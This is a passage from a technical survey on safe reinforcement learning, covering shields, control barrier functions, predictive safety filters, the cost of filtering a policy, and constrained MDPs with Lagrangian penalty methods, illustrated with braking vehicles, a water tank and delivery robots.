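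If the valve has to stay open for one more second, the level can be at most 97 litres, because it may rise by 2 and must stay below 100. With two compulsory seconds left the limit is 95, and with three it is 93. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, although the tank holds 100. Closing the valve commits the system to three seconds of possible outflow, so the level must be at least 4 litres first.

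Once the winning region is known, the shield permits every action that is certain to keep the system inside it and blocks the rest. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible, because for every blocked action, some environment that fits the model could later cause a violation. The real tank may never fill at the maximum rate, but the model doesn't rule it out.

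The same construction can moderate behaviour well before anything is about to go wrong. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) applies it to limits on speed and higher derivatives of position. In simulation, higher-order shields tended to keep the agent away from high speeds and sharp turns.

### Permitted lists and replaced actions

A *pre-shield* gives the planner a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the planner propose any action and replaces that action only if it is unsafe.

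Replacement works even with a fully trained policy that has no information about the shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pranger and Könighofer note that a permitted list requires a learning algorithm that can restrict its choice to a subset of actions. Replacement works with any algorithm, but it can bias what the algorithm learns. Someone also has to choose the replacement, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the learner values most. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its actions and the shield execute the highest-ranked safe one. This preserves more of the planner's preferences than a Simplex switch, which hands all control to the backup.

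A shield's list of permitted actions covers only the present state, so the list alone doesn't make a planner anticipate the rule. A planner that searches ahead still assumes that every action will be available three steps later, unless it can also query the shield for future states. Masked Q-learning avoids this problem because it uses only the actions permitted in the next state whenever it computes a target.

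The shield's memory is a further obstacle, because a planner that observes only the water level can't predict whether the valve will be locked. To show that learning still converges, Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the learner also observes the shield's state.

### Allowing some risk

A classical shield treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one, so in a random world it may block most actions. Probabilistic shields instead compare each action's risk with a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk as

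risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

where p(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from the next state s′, over the remaining steps. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below the threshold. If there are none, it permits only the least risky.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses a relative threshold δ. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, if the safest action carries a 10% risk, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 20%. If a completely safe action exists, the shield allows only completely safe actions.

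All these calculations assume that the system will act as safely as possible afterwards, but a planner that prioritises speed may not. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions and at each one takes a shortcut with a 5% risk of an accident. If a safe route is always available afterwards, every shortcut passes a 5% threshold, but the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield can't limit the total risk without interfering with some acceptable policies. Their counterexample amounts to a robot that enters one of two rooms at random, each with a safe exit and a fatal one. The designer accepts a total risk of 50%. A policy that takes the fatal exit in just one of the rooms, either left or right, meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail.

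When the robot heads for the fatal exit on the left, the shield has no record of what the robot would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with a policy that met the limit, but if it allows such moves in both rooms, it lets through the policy that is certain to fail. Heck and colleagues construct a five-state problem of this kind for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

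One compromise is an *optimistic* shield, which assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it did not take. It never interferes with a policy that meets the risk limit, but it can let the total risk exceed that limit. Another is a *pessimistic* shield, which assumes the worst about those paths. It guarantees the limit, but in experiments it permitted only the actions that a classical shield would.

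Another version starts strict and becomes more permissive. After each episode, it adds the choices the agent proposed to those it allows, if the worst-case risk stays within the limit. Adding them during the episode would break the guarantee. A robot in the left room could then unlock the left exit, and on another run it could unlock the right one, for a total risk of 100%. The main weakness of this approach is that a permissive shield can require a very large record of past choices.

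Shields that depend on history are also harder for a planner to anticipate. Under the optimistic shield, a planner with no model of the risk budget can use it up early on small conveniences, after which the shield permits only the safest actions.

### Safe sets for continuous motion

A vehicle moves through a continuum of states, which nobody can list one by one. Control engineers therefore often describe the safe set with a function h that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For the braking vehicle, a suitable function is

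h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance left over after a full stop. Under full braking h stays constant, because every metre driven also shortens the stopping distance by a metre. The set is therefore invariant.

A *control barrier function* turns such a set into a condition on each step:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(state)

Here γ is a setting of the filter between 0 and 1, unrelated to the discount factor. The system may use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining margin per step, so the margin never becomes negative. The filter then changes the proposed action as little as possible. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give this as an optimisation, which in the present notation is

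minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x)

where x is the state, u is the executed action and f(x, u) is the predicted next state.

At 20 m/s and ten checks per second, holding speed uses 2 m of margin per step. With γ = 1, the filter allows this until the margin is gone, so the vehicle brakes fully from 40 m. With γ = 0.1, holding speed requires 20 m of margin, so the filter starts to slow the vehicle just inside 60 m. Braking starts at about 0.5 m/s² and builds towards 5 m/s².

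The filter's ability to look ahead depends entirely on the choice of h. If the engineer had used the plain distance, h = d, the filter would not intervene when the vehicle was 3 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. One step later, at 1 m, no available braking force would satisfy the condition.

Finding a good h is the hard part. Schoellig and colleagues compare two methods. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* works backwards from the forbidden states on a grid and approximates the largest possible safe set, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Constructing a barrier function directly takes less computation, but the result usually covers only part of the safe set, and for nonlinear systems such a function is often difficult to find. Both kinds of function are quick to evaluate once they have been found.

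At every step, a *predictive safety filter* looks for a plan that begins as close as possible to the proposed action, respects all limits for a fixed number of steps, and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. This avoids computing a large safe set. If such a plan can begin with the proposed action itself, the action passes unchanged. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) also covers the case where the filter finds no new plan, by shortening the horizon step by step until the system reaches the safe set. *Model predictive shielding* is simpler because it only simulates a fixed backup policy from the next state and checks whether that policy would keep the system safe.

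### What looking ahead costs

For small problems, computing a shield in advance is quick. Alshiekh and colleagues needed two seconds or less for each of their grid worlds, for a simulated car and for the water tank. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Könighofer and colleagues cite an offline shield for several moving agents that took about six hours to compute on a laptop, for a horizon of only 10 steps.

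Their own method, *online shielding*, analyses only the states that the agent could reach soon. They tested it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the agent makes decisions only at crossings. While its snake travels along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each exit from the next crossing, taking into account what the opponent might do in the meantime. If the opponent commits to a direction early, the shield can update its estimates. Könighofer and colleagues measured 200 computations for each setting:

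| Steps ahead | Average time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 20 | Under 1 second | About 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 | More than 10 seconds | Minutes |

Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. The length of the snakes made little difference to it, even though the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with that length. Online shielding therefore handles large environments well, but not distant dangers. It also isn't guaranteed to finish in time, so it suits systems that can wait for the answer. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s, for example, would cover 60 m during a three-second computation.

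Recent tools have made shields easier to use without removing these limits. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy, a Python library, builds a shield from a model file, a safety property and a threshold. In their example, the shield blocks any action with more than a 5% risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The library computes all risks once, before training, and can treat other agents as worst-case opponents. It also generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds. For other environments, someone still has to write the model, and because the software represents every state explicitly, the method is still limited to small state spaces.

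Predictive filters shift computation to run time by solving an optimisation problem at every step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning and Control* (2025), Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues trained a planner for a simulated drifting car. Adding a filter with a 10-step horizon lengthened training from 16 hours 43 minutes to 19 hours 15 minutes.

### Short horizons, wrong models and hidden states

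A horizon that is too short can make a rule too permissive or too strict. Suppose a rule checks only for collisions within the next two seconds. A vehicle that starts braking fully at 20 m/s covers 30 m in that time, so the rule detects no unavoidable collision until the obstacle is 30 m away. This is the late trigger from the earlier example, even though this rule models the brakes correctly.

A predictive filter that requires every plan to end at a standstill has the opposite problem, because it rejects safe plans. The vehicle can stop within two seconds only from 10 m/s or less, so a filter with a two-second horizon finds no acceptable plan at 20 m/s, even on an empty road. It needs a four-second horizon or a looser final condition, such as allowing any speed that leaves enough free road to stop.

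Errors in the model are more dangerous because the rule cannot detect them. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s² instead of 5, a trigger at 40 m leads to an impact at about 12.6 m/s. Designing for the wet road moves the trigger to about 67 m, which is 27 m earlier than a dry road requires. In shield synthesis, the guarantee does not cover behaviour outside the model, such as a tank that fills at 3 litres per second. Alshiekh and colleagues count any such behaviour as a win for the system, since the shield only has to work in environments that the model describes.

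Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that predictive filters can also fail when the system deviates even slightly from the model. They add a second optimisation that always has a solution because it penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them. It steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

The drifting car shows how large the errors can become. Its filter was supposed to keep the car within 1.5 m of its path, using a simplified model that assumed constant speed and rotation over the horizon. Zhou and colleagues found that early in training the filter corrected the planner heavily, yet some episodes still ended because the car had strayed more than 5 m from its path.

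A shield can work even if some details of its model are wrong. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, show that a shield against forbidden states needs no probabilities. The model must include every transition that can happen, but extra transitions only make the shield stricter.

Their main subject is a system that can't observe its full state. The shield keeps track of every state the system might be in and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. If sensors place an obstacle somewhere between 40 and 60 m away, the system has to act as if it were at 40 m. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is harmless unless there is a gas leak. An agent that can't rule out a leak isn't allowed to switch on the light. A shield designed only to avoid forbidden states can end up with no permitted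 actions.

### A safe stop on the wrong road

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the shorter of two roads, and the planner has no information about it. A well-designed filter stops the vehicle in front of the tree. The planner keeps proposing to drive on and the filter keeps overriding it, so the vehicle stays where it is. It has avoided a hopeless state but will not reach its destination.

The least-change principle contributes to filters stopping a planner at an obstacle instead of steering it around. In *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026), Deng, Lan and colleagues consider a planner that heads straight for an obstacle at speed v. Stopping changes the proposed velocity by v, for a squared penalty of v². Moving sideways along the obstacle at speed w has a penalty of v² + w², which is always larger, so the filter stops the planner. Deng and colleagues add a second penalty, on changes in speed. The total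 penalty is then 2v² for a full stop but 1.5v² for moving sideways at half speed, so the system slides along the obstacle.

Their controller plans from camera images and searches for an alternative only when a learned model predicts danger. On a task with a simulated arm, the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation rose from 8.5% to about 50%. Violations still occurred in 37.83% of runs, down from 84.5%, because a learned estimate of risk comes with no guarantee. The sideways movement is also only a local correction. The system chooses it because it resembles the original proposal, and it may not lead to the goal.

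Carr and colleagues include the goal in the shield's specification, so the shield also blocks actions after which reaching the goal could no longer be guaranteed. If the model included the tree and the vehicle had no room to turn round there, this shield would stop it from entering the road. But the shield can't make the agent go to the goal, and arrival is guaranteed only if the agent keeps trying all its permitted actions. The shield also doesn't rank permitted routes by length or by how many interventions each will involve.

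The delivery robot has the same problem. A rule that looks further ahead could turn it back well before the kerb and avoid part of the 10-minute delay. But the planner would still estimate 4 minutes for the crossing and choose it again on the next trip.

The planner can change that choice only if it has information about the rule. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary handovers. Schoellig and colleagues point out that an invariant set can also be used as a constraint in the controller's own optimisation, which is common in model predictive control, where the controller replans at every step. A planner built this way picks the best plan from those that stay in the safe set, before any filter has to act.

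## What proofs and tests say about the cost of filtering

Filtering has a reputation for reducing performance because it forbids some profitable actions and interferes with a learner's attempts to find out what works. An unfiltered policy may perform better by taking risks that nobody would accept, so a more useful benchmark is the best policy that never breaks the rule. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, by this standard, a good enough filter does not reduce long-run performance if the policy trains with the filter on. This guarantee does not cover planners trained without the filter.

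### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues start from an MDP with a set of failure states. A policy is safe only if its probability of ever entering a failure state is zero, so no amount of reward makes up for a rare failure. The largest invariant safe set, Ω*, contains every state from which some policy is safe. An action is safe in a given state if every next state it could lead to is in Ω*.

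A *perfect* filter, φ(s, a), replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. Treating it as part of the environment gives the *filtered MDP*:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

R_φ(s, a) = R(s, φ(s, a))

Here a is the proposed action. The policy may propose any action, and the next state and reward result from the action that gets through the filter.

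The theorem covers safety, convergence and performance. If the system starts in Ω*, no sequence of proposals can take it out of Ω*, so training is safe however bad the policy is. The filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP with bounded rewards, so any algorithm that converges on such MDPs also converges on this one. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered MDP, it also comes within ε of the best always-safe policy's return in the original MDP when run through the same filter.

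The proof of the performance result compares two value equations. In the filtered MDP, the best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [ R(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) · V(s′) ]

and for policies restricted to safe actions it satisfies

V(s) = max over safe a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

In the filtered equation, the proposal a appears only inside φ. As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) produces every safe action and no unsafe ones, because the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged. Both maxima are therefore taken over the same options. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal values are equal. Any given policy also has the same value under both descriptions, because the executed actions, states and rewards are identical.

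The argument holds whether the filter substitutes an emergency stop, a gentle swerve or any other safe action, because a fully trained policy can propose the best safe action itself.

### Why Q-learning anticipates the filter here

The theorem covers Q-learning, even though Q-learning ignored overrides in the earlier examples. The difference arises because the learner in the filtered MDP credits each outcome to the action it proposed, so the filter's effects enter the values it learns. If the rule turns the delivery robot back from the crossing on every trip, a robot that records its proposals learns to take the 7-minute detour, which is the best any always-safe robot could do.

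The policy that Oh and colleagues describe as agnostic to the filter is so only in the sense that it gets no description of the filter. Its training data are full of the filter's effects. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), an earlier work on the same training method, on-policy algorithms have to store the proposed action, while off-policy ones may store either the proposal or the filter's correction. Storing the correction fits the theorem only if the learner also filters the next action when it computes its target, as in one of the two designs that Markgraf and colleagues compared.

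A planner built without the filter computes its values from P and R instead of P_φ and R_φ, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the example, it estimates that the crossing will take 4 minutes, but the crossing takes 14. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such planners kept proposing unsafe actions and were repeatedly overridden. Hu and colleagues' shield for an overtaking car also intervenes only when an action might take the car out of the safe set, and a planner with no model of that shield still lost efficiency.

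### What the guarantee requires

The theorem rests on several conditions, some of them hard to meet:

- The filter must be perfect. If it is too permissive, the system can fail. If it is too strict, the proof still works for the smaller set of states that the filter allows, but the benchmark becomes the best policy that stays in that smaller set. A filter that wrongly closes a safe 4-minute passage costs the delivery robot 3 minutes on every trip, and no amount of training recovers them.
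- Every episode must start in Ω*. The braking vehicle that is 30 m from its obstacle at 20 m/s is already outside it.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter must stay the same over time, and the rewards must be bounded.
- The policy must train with the filter in place and run with the same filter afterwards. A different filter creates a different filtered MDP, for which the learned values may be wrong.
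- The algorithm's own conditions, such as enough exploration, must still hold when the filter is on.

Perfect filters are rare. Oh and colleagues say dynamic programming can compute one for systems with up to about six continuous state variables, but many robots have dozens.

The result also applies only to the end of training. During training, many unsafe proposals lead to the same correction, which can leave a policy with no gradient to follow (see the section on learning algorithms). Markgraf and colleagues found that a penalty on corrections helped A2C balance a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor. But the penalty also changes the reward, and therefore which policy is best. In a navigation task where the shortest route runs close to obstacles, the penalty made results slightly worse.

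*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to contests between two robots. A perfect filter here keeps its robot safe whatever the opponent does. If both robots have one and reach an equilibrium in the filtered game, meaning neither can gain by changing its policy, then the policies they execute are also an equilibrium among safe policies. The guarantee against being outplayed is weaker than the safety guarantee because it covers only opponents that also keep to safe actions.

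### Tests of the theorem

Oh and colleagues tested their method on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for reinforcement learning with safety constraints. In *Goal*, a small wheeled robot drives to a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing the surrounding wall. In *Circle*, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a walled square.

The robot observes 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for an exact filter. The researchers therefore trained a fallback policy to keep the robot safe, along with an estimate of how safe each state is, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter relies on the estimate. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action if the robot reaches a safe stop.

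The policy was trained under both filters with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. One comparison used SAC with no filter, where a violation ended the episode, so the robot lost all later reward. The other used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected number of violations within a set limit. Each method was run with five random seeds.

The rollout filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, because its estimate contains errors, but fewer than SAC or CPO. In Goal, both filtered policies got about as much reward as unfiltered SAC. CPO got much less within the common limit of 100,000 steps and caught up only with more training. In Circle, the policy with the rollout filter learned fastest and got more reward than all the others, including CPO after convergence. The filter probably helped because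 driving fast near a wall often ends in a crash, and without the filter much of the training would consist of episodes that end early.

These tests are good evidence that a working filter doesn't have to reduce returns. They don't check the theorem's central equality, since nobody knows what return the best always-safe policy would get in these tasks. The rollout filter also isn't perfect, because it rejects a safe action whenever its particular fallback would fail to stop in time afterward.

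*FAITH* tests the theorem more directly on a simple problem with a known answer. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and has to stay within 1 unit of the centre. The reward draws it towards points 2 units out, so the best safe behaviour is to approach the edge and brake just in time. The best safe controller scores −219.37. A policy trained through an exact filter with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, scored −219.40, almost exactly what the theorem predicts.

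The method in *FAITH* also learns the filter, and its return was −220.64. When the researchers stopped training the policy through the filter but still ran it with the filter on, the return fell to −230.45. In a version of the Circle task, the same change cut the average return from 19.2 to 9.0, though results varied widely across the three training runs. Some of this loss probably came from the filter itself, because a policy that doesn't adapt produces more unsafe actions, and these fill the data used to train the filter. The share of safe episodes also fell, from 100% to about 98% in both tasks.

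### When the smallest correction costs more

Engineers often have to filter a controller they can't retrain, which makes the filter's choice of replacement action especially important. Most filters pick the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed. A controller with no model of the filter may steer back towards the safety boundary as soon as it regains control, and the filter then corrects it again. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes this rapid switching, known as *chattering*. Chattering can weaken the safety guarantee, because the filter's model may be inaccurate for commands that change so quickly.

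Corrections can also disrupt a longer plan. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tests a safety filter on simulated drones that have learned to keep apart while their satellite positioning is unreliable. When the filter looked 20 seconds ahead, it intervened often and disrupted avoidance manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over many steps. It also reacted strongly to small errors in estimated velocity. The drones were no safer than without the filter, and by some measures less safe.

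The braking vehicle shows why making the smallest correction at each step can lead to a high total cost. Suppose its controller always proposes to hold the current speed, and the cost of a correction is the square of the braking it adds, counted ten times per second. A filter that waits until the last moment brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² for 4 seconds, which costs 40 × 25 = 1,000. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from 80 m away takes 8 seconds and costs 80 × 6.25 = 500. To get the lower total, the filter has to start correcting while the controller's proposal is still safe.

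Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, built a filter that does this. They keep the controller fixed and measure its *cumulative intervention cost*:

J = Σ ‖u_k − κ(x_k)‖²

where κ(x_k) is the command that the controller proposes in state x_k, u_k is the executed command, and the sum runs over all steps. The *cost-to-go*, V*(x), is the lowest total cost of corrections possible from state x onwards, among command sequences that satisfy the barrier condition at every step. For any permitted command u that leads from x to x′,

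‖u − κ(x)‖² + V*(x′) − V*(x) ≥ 0

The left side is how much this command raises the total above the best achievable total, so it is zero for an optimal command.

Computing V* exactly takes too long for a moving vehicle. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore solved many examples offline and trained a neural network, W, to estimate it. At each step, their filter solves

minimise ½‖u − κ(x)‖² + (λ/2) · δ²

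subject to the barrier condition and to

‖u − κ(x)‖² + W(x′) − W(x) ≤ η + δ, with δ ≥ 0

η is a tolerance, and δ lets the filter exceed it with a penalty set by λ. The barrier condition has no such allowance, so safety doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. A bad estimate can only make the filter intervene wastefully.

They tested the new filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past two spherical obstacles. In one run, the controller's first command was already safe, so an ordinary filter passed it on at no immediate cost. The network estimated that this command would add about 2.0 to the total cost. The new filter changed the velocity early, which added an immediate cost of 0.72 but reduced the estimated future cost by almost as much. By the end of the run, the total cost was 218.0 with the ordinary filter and 93.6 with the new one. The quadrotor's closest approach to an obstacle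 was about 6 cm with the ordinary filter and 22 cm with the new one.

Over 100 starting positions that the researchers had not used for training or tuning, the averages were:

| Filter | Cumulative intervention cost | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction now | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Learned cost-to-go | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Prediction over 15 steps | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The learned filter cut the cost by 49.5% on average and had a lower cost than the ordinary filter from every starting position. Two more networks, trained from different random initialisations, cut it by 50.6% and 49.2%. Predicting 15 steps of corrections worked even better but took about seven times as long to compute.

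Autenrieb and colleagues also derive a limit on the cost of a completed run. Adding up the condition on W over N steps cancels every W term except those at the two ends:

J ≤ W(x_0) − W(x_N) + N · η + Σ δ_k

For the run above, this gives at most 100.67, under the ordinary filter's 218.0. It doesn't guarantee an improvement in advance, because nobody knows the values of δ until the run is over.

The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, and the filter had an exact model of the simulated quadrotor. Every filter in the table brought the quadrotor safely to its goal from all 100 starts, so the experiment shows a reduction in intervention, not an increase in completed tasks. The network's estimates also apply to only one controller, and a new controller would need a new network to get the same reduction. The filter sometimes changes proposals that are already safe, so it isn't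 perfect in Oh and colleagues' sense, and their theorem doesn't cover policies that train with it.

### A bound on the lost return

Engineers might want to know in advance how much return a filter could cost a fixed policy. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, prove a bound that depends on how far the filter changes the policy's choices:

return with filter ≥ return without filter − √2 · γ · A · √D / (1 − γ)²

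D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered policy and the original one across all states. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A is the largest amount by which any single action can be better or worse than the policy's average in the same state. The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the filter can change the probability of any set of actions by at most √(D/2). It then uses a known result to derive a limit on lost return from the limit on these changes.

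The bound is very loose. Suppose the original policy chooses a safe action 99% of the time in every state, and the filter removes the other 1%. D is then ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, the bound allows a loss of about 1,400, but if the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no policy can have a total discounted reward above 100. If the filter ever substitutes an action that the original policy would never choose, as every correction to a deterministic policy does, D is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss.

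In a parking simulation, Jun and Joa combined four learned policies, each trained to reach a different parking space, and used a wall to block the spaces that the combined policy initially favoured. With a filter that looked 2 seconds ahead and stayed close to the single most likely plan, the car never reached a space in 50 runs. Jun and Joa's own filter considers all four plans and picks a safe trajectory that is likely under the combined policy. With this filter, the car reached a space in all 50 runs. The car never collided under either filter.

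The average return was 213 with the single-plan filter and 366 with the other, so much of the loss came from following a plan that the wall had ruled out. The original policy's return was 528, but Jun and Joa measured that without obstacles. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from driving around obstacles, which even a perfect planner would have to do.

Their filter, which considered every plan, did worse than the single-plan filter when the wall was removed and the lookahead stayed at 2 seconds. It reached a space in 49 of 50 runs and earned 360, while the single-plan filter reached one in all 50 and earned 382.

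### Filters that refuse safe actions

Training can't make up for a filter that forbids too much. *FAITH* trained the same algorithm through different filters on a task with a point moving on a line. The return was −219.40 with the exact filter and −241.39 with a filter based on a simplified model that ignored the limit on acceleration. A looser setting of the simplified filter raised the return to −187.46, but every episode was then unsafe.

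For the camera-based filters they compared, Mootz and colleagues use a quantity called *overlap* to measure how much the robot's compressed description of a situation forces a filter to refuse safe actions. They sort recorded examples into cells, each containing similar actions in situations that the description represents similarly. The overlap is the share of safe examples that fall in a cell with at least one dangerous example.

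If a filter makes one decision per cell and has to refuse every dangerous example in the data, it must refuse every cell that contains one. It also refuses all the safe examples in those cells, so the smallest share of safe examples it can refuse is the overlap, the share that falls in cells with a dangerous example.

They applied this to a simulated ball that has to get through a maze with a block in it. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. One filter used the planner's own description of the scene, which had an overlap of 96–97%. Another used a version of that description also trained on safety labels, which had an overlap of 94–96%. A separate description, trained only to predict danger, had an overlap of 44–46%.

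For actual use, the researchers trained a classifier on each description and set its threshold to miss about 2% of dangerous actions. The classifiers refused 30% of safe actions with the planner's description, 32% with the jointly trained one and 16% with the separate one. These rates are far lower than the overlap would suggest because the classifiers can make distinctions within a cell.

They then ran the same planner, without retraining it, with each filter. For the separate description, they used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions.

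| Filter works from | Goals reached | Stopped short of the goal | Runs ending in a wall contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% |
| Planner's description | 39% | 61% | 1% |
| Jointly trained description | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| Separate safety description | 72% | 22% | 6% |

The goal and stop figures cover only runs in which the block left a way to the goal. With the separate description, the filter prevented most wall contacts without reducing the number of goals reached, but it allowed more contacts than the stricter filters did.

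Making the other filters stricter didn't make them reliable at catching dangers caused by the block, because the planner's description leaves the block out almost entirely. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The output of the filter using the planner's description was the same for both scenes in every pair. This filter missed about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but 15% of those made dangerous by the block. The filter with the separate description missed 3% of those.

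The classifier's own errors also contribute to the refusals, so a better description alone would not prevent them all. A classifier that received the true state, including the block's position, still refused 26% of safe actions at the same threshold, more than the one that worked from the separate description.

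## Constraints built into the planning problem

A policy that trains through a filter learns about a hazard only from the filter's corrections. Designers can also describe the hazard in the planning problem itself, so the planner accounts for it with or without a filter. The standard way to do this is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which scores danger separately from reward and limits the danger score.

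### A budget for expected cost

A CMDP is an MDP with a cost function, C(s, a), and a budget, β. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected cost of a policy π in the same way as its return:

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · C(s_t, a_t) ]

The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π), among those whose expected cost, J_C(π), is at most the budget β. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

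The expected future cost from a state s is

V_C(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [ C(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_C(s′) ]

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. This equation carries the cost of a crash back to the states that lead to it. Suppose the braking vehicle from the earlier example has a cost of 1 for a collision and no discounting, so that V_C is the probability of a collision. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, V_C is 1 whatever the vehicle does. For a policy that holds its speed until the 30 m mark, V_C is already 1 at 80 m, where every action still looks harmless. A planner with a small collision budget rejects this policy and brakes earlier, even if it has no model of the emergency brake.

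A planner can account for a hazard without anticipating the rule meant to prevent it. If a rule turns the delivery robot back at a crossing where nothing dangerous happens, a collision budget gives the robot no reason to avoid the crossing. The designer could instead set a budget for overrides, allowing them on at most 10% of trips. If the rule turns the robot back half the time, the robot can then use the crossing on 20% of trips. It averages 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.4 minutes, slightly longer than the 7 minutes it would average by always taking the detour, because its model still leaves out the delay from being turned back.

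If a problem is small and its probabilities are known, linear programming solves it exactly. The unknowns are how often the system takes each action in each state, and return and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies.

### Two routes

Suppose a robot earns 10 on route A but crashes on 2% of trips. On route B it earns 6 and never crashes. Its chance of crashing must be at most 1% per trip. If the robot takes A with probability p and B otherwise, it earns 6 + 4p on average and crashes with probability 0.02p. p can therefore be at most 0.5, so the best policy is to choose between the routes by tossing a fair coin. The robot then earns 8 on average and crashes on 1% of trips.

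Under a rule that allows no risk, the robot would choose B every time and earn 6. The CMDP's policy earns 2 more per trip on average, but the robot crashes about once in every hundred trips. The policy also doesn't keep every trip within 1%, because the risk is 2% whenever the coin picks A. The main weakness of a budget on expected cost is that it limits only the average, so the robot can satisfy it and still crash.

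The designer can reduce crashes by tightening the budget. At 0.1%, the robot takes A on only 5% of trips and earns 6.2. A rule that allows no risk is harder to use when every option has some. If B also had a tiny chance of a crash, the rule would forbid both routes, while the designer could still use a CMDP to weigh them.

### Finding the price of a crash

The *Lagrangian method* turns the budget into a price. It gives the planner an ordinary MDP in which each unit of cost reduces the reward by λ, and adjusts λ until the policy meets the budget. The planner maximises

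J(π) − λ · [ J_C(π) − β ]

and after each round of training the algorithm updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · [ J_C(π) − β ])

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. For the two routes, the scores without the constant λβ are:

| Price per crash | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 6 | A |
| 200 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 300 | 4 | 6 | B |

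The routes tie at a price of 200, since 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 6. At that price, every way of choosing between them is optimal, including the fair coin.

Suppose the penalty weight starts at 0 and α is 1,000. Each round on A raises the weight by 1,000 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 10, and each round on B lowers it by 10. The robot spends the first 20 rounds on A, taking twice the permitted risk. After that, the weight moves back and forth around 200 and the robot alternates between the routes. Its average risk over many rounds approaches the permitted level, but an engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that always takes A or always takes B.

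*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem is general. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third area between them. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the task. No fixed weighting of the three rewards singles out this policy, because equal weights make all policies tie and other weights favour policies that neglect at least one region.

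To fix this, they add the penalty weights for the constraints to the state. The policy learns what to do at every value of the weights, and the system keeps updating them while it operates. They prove that the resulting behaviour meets the constraints in the long run and comes close to the best possible return. The policy never settles, though, so the robot keeps alternating between the routes after training.

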